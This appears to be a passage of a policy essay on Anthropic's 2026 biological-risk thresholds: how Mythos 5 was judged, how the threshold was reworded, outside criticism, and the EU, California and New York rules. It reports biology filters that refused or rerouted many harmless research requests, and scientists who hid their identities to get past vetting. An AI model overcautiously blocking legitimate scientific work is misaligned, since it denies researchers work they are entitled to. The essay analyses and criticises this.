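This reasoning is sensible as long as newer models are at least as capable as older ones, but it can preserve an early mistake. If Anthropic wrongly treated a harmless first model as dangerous, it would classify every stronger successor the same way. To reverse the classification, the company would need a convincing negative result, which is hard to get from any trial.

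Anthropic may also spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant safeguards are already in place, since the answer no longer affects the release. But forecasters then lose information about how uplift changes, and Anthropic would need the same information to decide whether the safeguards are still worthwhile.

Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy on 24 February. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic decided whether each model required a particular safety level, so its system cards focused on tests that could rule a threshold in or out. Under the new version, it must still address the thresholds, but it also publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including the effect of their safeguards.

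For CB-1, the current policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that using or stealing a model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer can meet this standard with a very capable model by showing that the safeguards work, without waiting for someone else to prove that the model is dangerous.

But this is a recommendation to the whole industry, not an unconditional promise. Anthropic expects to meet it for CB-1, but reserves the right to depart from its wider recommendations if competitors do not follow them. It argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. That is a reasonable concern, but reserving this right weakens the 2025 commitment not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Outsiders can now infer less about whether Anthropic would stop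 from a forecast that a model will soon be dangerous.

### A disputed line for novel weapons

The harder decisions in 2026 concerned CB-2, the threshold for help with new chemical or biological weapons. In April, Anthropic defined it as the ability to significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause far more damage than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was below this threshold because it had weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement.

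Anthropic acknowledged that a very literal reading of the threshold would give a different answer, because Mythos Preview and many other models already made such teams more productive in general, which might count as significant help. The company had intended the threshold to mark a much larger change, comparable to giving a team continuous access to a world-leading expert, and wrote that it would probably revise the wording.

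Anthropic made the revision on 26 May, two weeks before it launched Mythos 5. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic described it as a clarification, not a substantive change. The table compares the April wording with the policy in force since July.

| | April 2026 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significantly helps a team | Can replace scarce specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
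| Example of a team | Moderate resources and expert support | Millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The current wording requires more of the model but less damage. It also states the baseline explicitly, comparing what a team could do with a new model to what it could do with the best AI models of 2023. Comparing each model only with the one before can hide a large increase that builds up in small steps, and a fixed baseline avoids this.

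The new wording may have affected whether Mythos 5 crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic thought the model could probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That sounds close to significant help under the April wording, but the model fell short under the new wording because it could not replace most forms of world-class expertise. Anthropic had explained its narrower interpretation before the revision, so it does not appear to have changed the wording to excuse Mythos 5. Still, a forecast of when a model will cross CB-2 could be wrong simply because the definition changes.

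In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August risk report, Mowshowitz accepts that a model replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about excluding other ways a model could help. He also expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If he is right, people outside the companies should give less weight to the threshold label and more to the accompanying evidence and safeguards.

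### How close was Mythos 5?

Anthropic considered Mythos 5 near the CB-2 threshold and called its decision "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from the defensive crop exercise, in which generalists with the model did as well as specialists or better. Several experts who tested Mythos 5 also reported that it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

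In a further test, models had to predict which modified versions of a harmless virus, used to deliver gene therapies, would assemble properly. The data were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Mythos 5 had the best median score in every version of the test. It also performed steadily when given potentially misleading training data, which had made earlier models do worse. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement, one of the abilities it had thought were missing.

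However, reviewers rarely considered the model's ideas novel. It carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them, and underestimated how errors accumulate over a long project. Anthropic also could not test the designs in a laboratory, so a plan that impressed reviewers might fail and one they rejected might succeed.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but added safeguards anyway. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters on advanced biology research, and planned to give vetted scientists access to the biological capabilities of Mythos 5. These restrictions resemble the extension of existing protections to a wider range of uses that its policy calls for after a model crosses CB-2.

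| Model (2026) | Judgement on CB-2 | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Not crossed | CB-1 protections |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Not crossed, but near the border | CB-1 protections and limits on advanced research |
| Opus 5 (July) | Not crossed | CB-1 protections |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Not crossed | Same expanded limits as Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Not crossed | Strong filters on the public version, Fable 5.2 |

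Anthropic described Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, so there was little reason to expect it to come closer to the border. Mythos 5.1 showed only modest gains over Mythos 5. Anthropic kept the public and restricted versions separate when it launched the latest models in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The CB-2 judgement still matters for security. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations would probably require models that cross the CB-2 threshold to have protection roughly in line with RAND's security level 4, which is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic does not promise this in its own plan. In June, the company thought a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by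 stealing the weights. It did not believe such states were prioritising this. A filter can therefore reduce the risk from ordinary users but leave much of the risk from the most capable attackers.

### When a forecast is enough

Anthropic allows a forecast to trigger one of its thresholds, but that threshold is for automated AI research, not misuse. It is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, and AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and not on what current ones had done.

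The day before, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.2 itself did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. This is compatible with the later statement, which was about the expected course of research rather than a particular model.

CB-1 and CB-2, by contrast, describe what AI systems can do. A biological version of the forecasting rule might require stronger safeguards once the company expects a model to cross CB-2 within six months. The company would have more time to improve security, but it would need a forecast it could defend. Research progress is easier to measure repeatedly than biological uplift, for which nobody has published a comparable series of laboratory trials. Anthropic's extra filters for Mythos 5 provided some of the same protection without a formal forecast.

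*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces the obstacles to making a weapon. This would formalise what Anthropic did when it responded to Mythos 5, a model near a threshold.

Warning levels based on the specific weaknesses holding a model back would probably be more informative than levels based on an average test score. Anthropic has repeatedly said that weak ideas and poor strategic judgement keep its models below CB-2. It could specify in advance what performance would show that a model had overcome each weakness, and which safeguard would follow. The levels would still depend on judgement, and a model might overcome both weaknesses at once.

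### Outside reviews of the evidence

People outside Anthropic have mostly agreed with its conclusions but objected to its methods. In September, outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 thought it unlikely that the model had crossed CB-2, but objected that Anthropic's decision depended on subjective ratings from a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten.

On Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, two of the three chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning they considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. That one rating lowers the mean to 2, a full level below the median of 3. With only three ratings, it is impossible to know whether the 0 reflects an unusual expert, an unusual task or a weakness that many other chemists would notice.

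The September reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model on an automated biology test. Human participants had two to three hours to analyse data and design RNA sequences, while the model had two hours of computer time and a limit on how much text it could process. The reviewers estimated that the people's resources cost two to ten times as much as the model's. The model might have scored higher with more resources, so they wanted Anthropic to show how its score changed with the amount of computing.

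They were most concerned about the lack of independent checking. Anthropic had given outside groups an early version of Mythos 5.1 to examine other risks, but had disclosed no comparable independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities. Even if Anthropic could not safely publish the details, outsiders given confidential access to the results could at least check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

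More formal tests might not solve the problem. Models have exceeded the levels that Anthropic considers notable on several automated biology tests, but the company still doesn't think they can replace leading scientists. In September, it announced plans to retire one long-running test because it increasingly doubted that high scores meant the models' designs would work. A small expert panel can notice failures that a saturated test misses, but its judgment would be more reliable if the panel were larger and independent.

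In November, Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, and thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have made the model dangerous. But he described decisions about new models as ultimately "a function of vibes", in which Anthropic gathers data and then makes an intuitive judgement. He thought this usually led to good decisions, but doubted it would reveal a sudden change in advance.

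His doubt is well founded, because the remaining barriers to CB-2 are mostly failures of judgement that experts notice after working with a finished model. A new training method or better software could remove them between two releases. The extra safeguards give some protection against this uncertainty, but they don't help forecast when the barriers will be removed.

### The burden on biologists

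Safeguards that act on uncertain evidence also block legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. It said they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

That average is a poor measure of the burden on biologists. Suppose 1% of a million sessions involve biology research, and the filter interrupts 80% of those. The filter would affect 8,000 sessions, or 0.8% of the total, even though it made the model nearly useless for biologists. An informative figure would be the share of scientists' legitimate requests that the filter stopped.

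Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions was rerouted from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Rerouting was less burdensome than a refusal, since users of the website or app still got an answer. But developers who built software on Fable 5 got no answer unless they set up a fallback. The weaker model's answer might also have been of little use to a scientist who needed the stronger one.

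*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while continuing to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for harm. If the filter had previously stopped 1,000 requests, it would now stop about 150. The figure doesn't show how many of the other 850 were harmless, or how many of the 150 are.

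The change can greatly affect whether a filter is worthwhile. In the earlier example, the filter cost $10 million, wrong refusals cost another $30 million a year, and the filter was worthwhile only if the annual chance of a $1 billion loss was at least 8%. If better targeting removed 85% of the wrong refusals without letting more attacks through, their cost would fall to $4.5 million and the required chance to 2.9%.

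Researchers in the remaining restricted fields can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. Anthropic had expanded the programme shortly before it launched version 5.2. This makes more sense than choosing between open access and a complete block, because vetting uses information about the person as well as the request. However, a trained scientist with harmful intentions may pass, and a legitimate researcher may find it harder to qualify without a well-known employer. In Anthropic's own cases from September, scientists hid their identities to get access, so verification would have to withstand deliberate deception.

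### International commitments and open weights

Governments have turned many of the companies' methods into public commitments. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed to monitor how close their models were to those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

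The companies choose their own thresholds, and no regulator enforces the commitments. Because they have to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, they can prepare before it becomes dangerous, but they promise to stop only if they assess the model's risk as high enough. Anthropic currently refuses to commit unilaterally to its industry-wide recommendations, which is in tension with that promise.

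In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, considered whether the government should restrict open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence of marginal risk, compare it with agreed warning signs, and keep the ability to act if the risk grew.

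Under the NTIA's advice, evidence of added risk would trigger restrictions, so the government would not have to wait for an attack. But monitoring might find that evidence too late, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The advice never had the force of law, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had requested it.

### What the law requires

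The European Union gives forecasts a more formal role. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose systemic risks. The Act presumes a model could pose such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

The code requires companies to define risk tiers based at least partly on capabilities, and to describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. They must also estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and use surveys or joint forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

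A forecast under the code does not by itself block a release. The company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for errors in its tests and for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment. The code does not set the size of this margin. Companies give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office but may publish only summaries, so outsiders may never be able to check the forecasts' accuracy.

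California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, focuses on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

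SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, including through expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law's duties apply without proof that such an incident has happened. But the law does not set a level of uplift at which a company must withhold a model, so a developer can comply and still misjudge the risk.

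The law also includes a form of marginal-risk test. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a general AI model. This test is stricter than comparing a new model with its competitors, because a company cannot dismiss a danger by pointing out that another chatbot already creates it.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned companies from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and made the law's requirements similar to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

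| Measure | What triggers action | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Assessed risk of a model, with monitoring as it approaches a threshold | Voluntary |
| NTIA advice on open weights | Evidence of added risk | Non-binding advice from a previous administration |
| EU Code of Practice | Present risk plus a safety margin; forecasts required for planning | Voluntary code under a binding law, with EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |
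| California's SB 53 | Developer's size and training compute; incidents trigger reports | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer's size and training compute; incidents trigger reports | Signed, but not yet in force |

These laws set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than Anthropic's voluntary policy, which uses the term only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. A model could therefore create a risk that California requires Anthropic to assess without coming near the COVID-scale damage in CB-2. Anthropic handles the legal definitions in a separate compliance framework. Forecasts of when models will become "catastrophically" dangerous are comparable only if they specify which definition they use.
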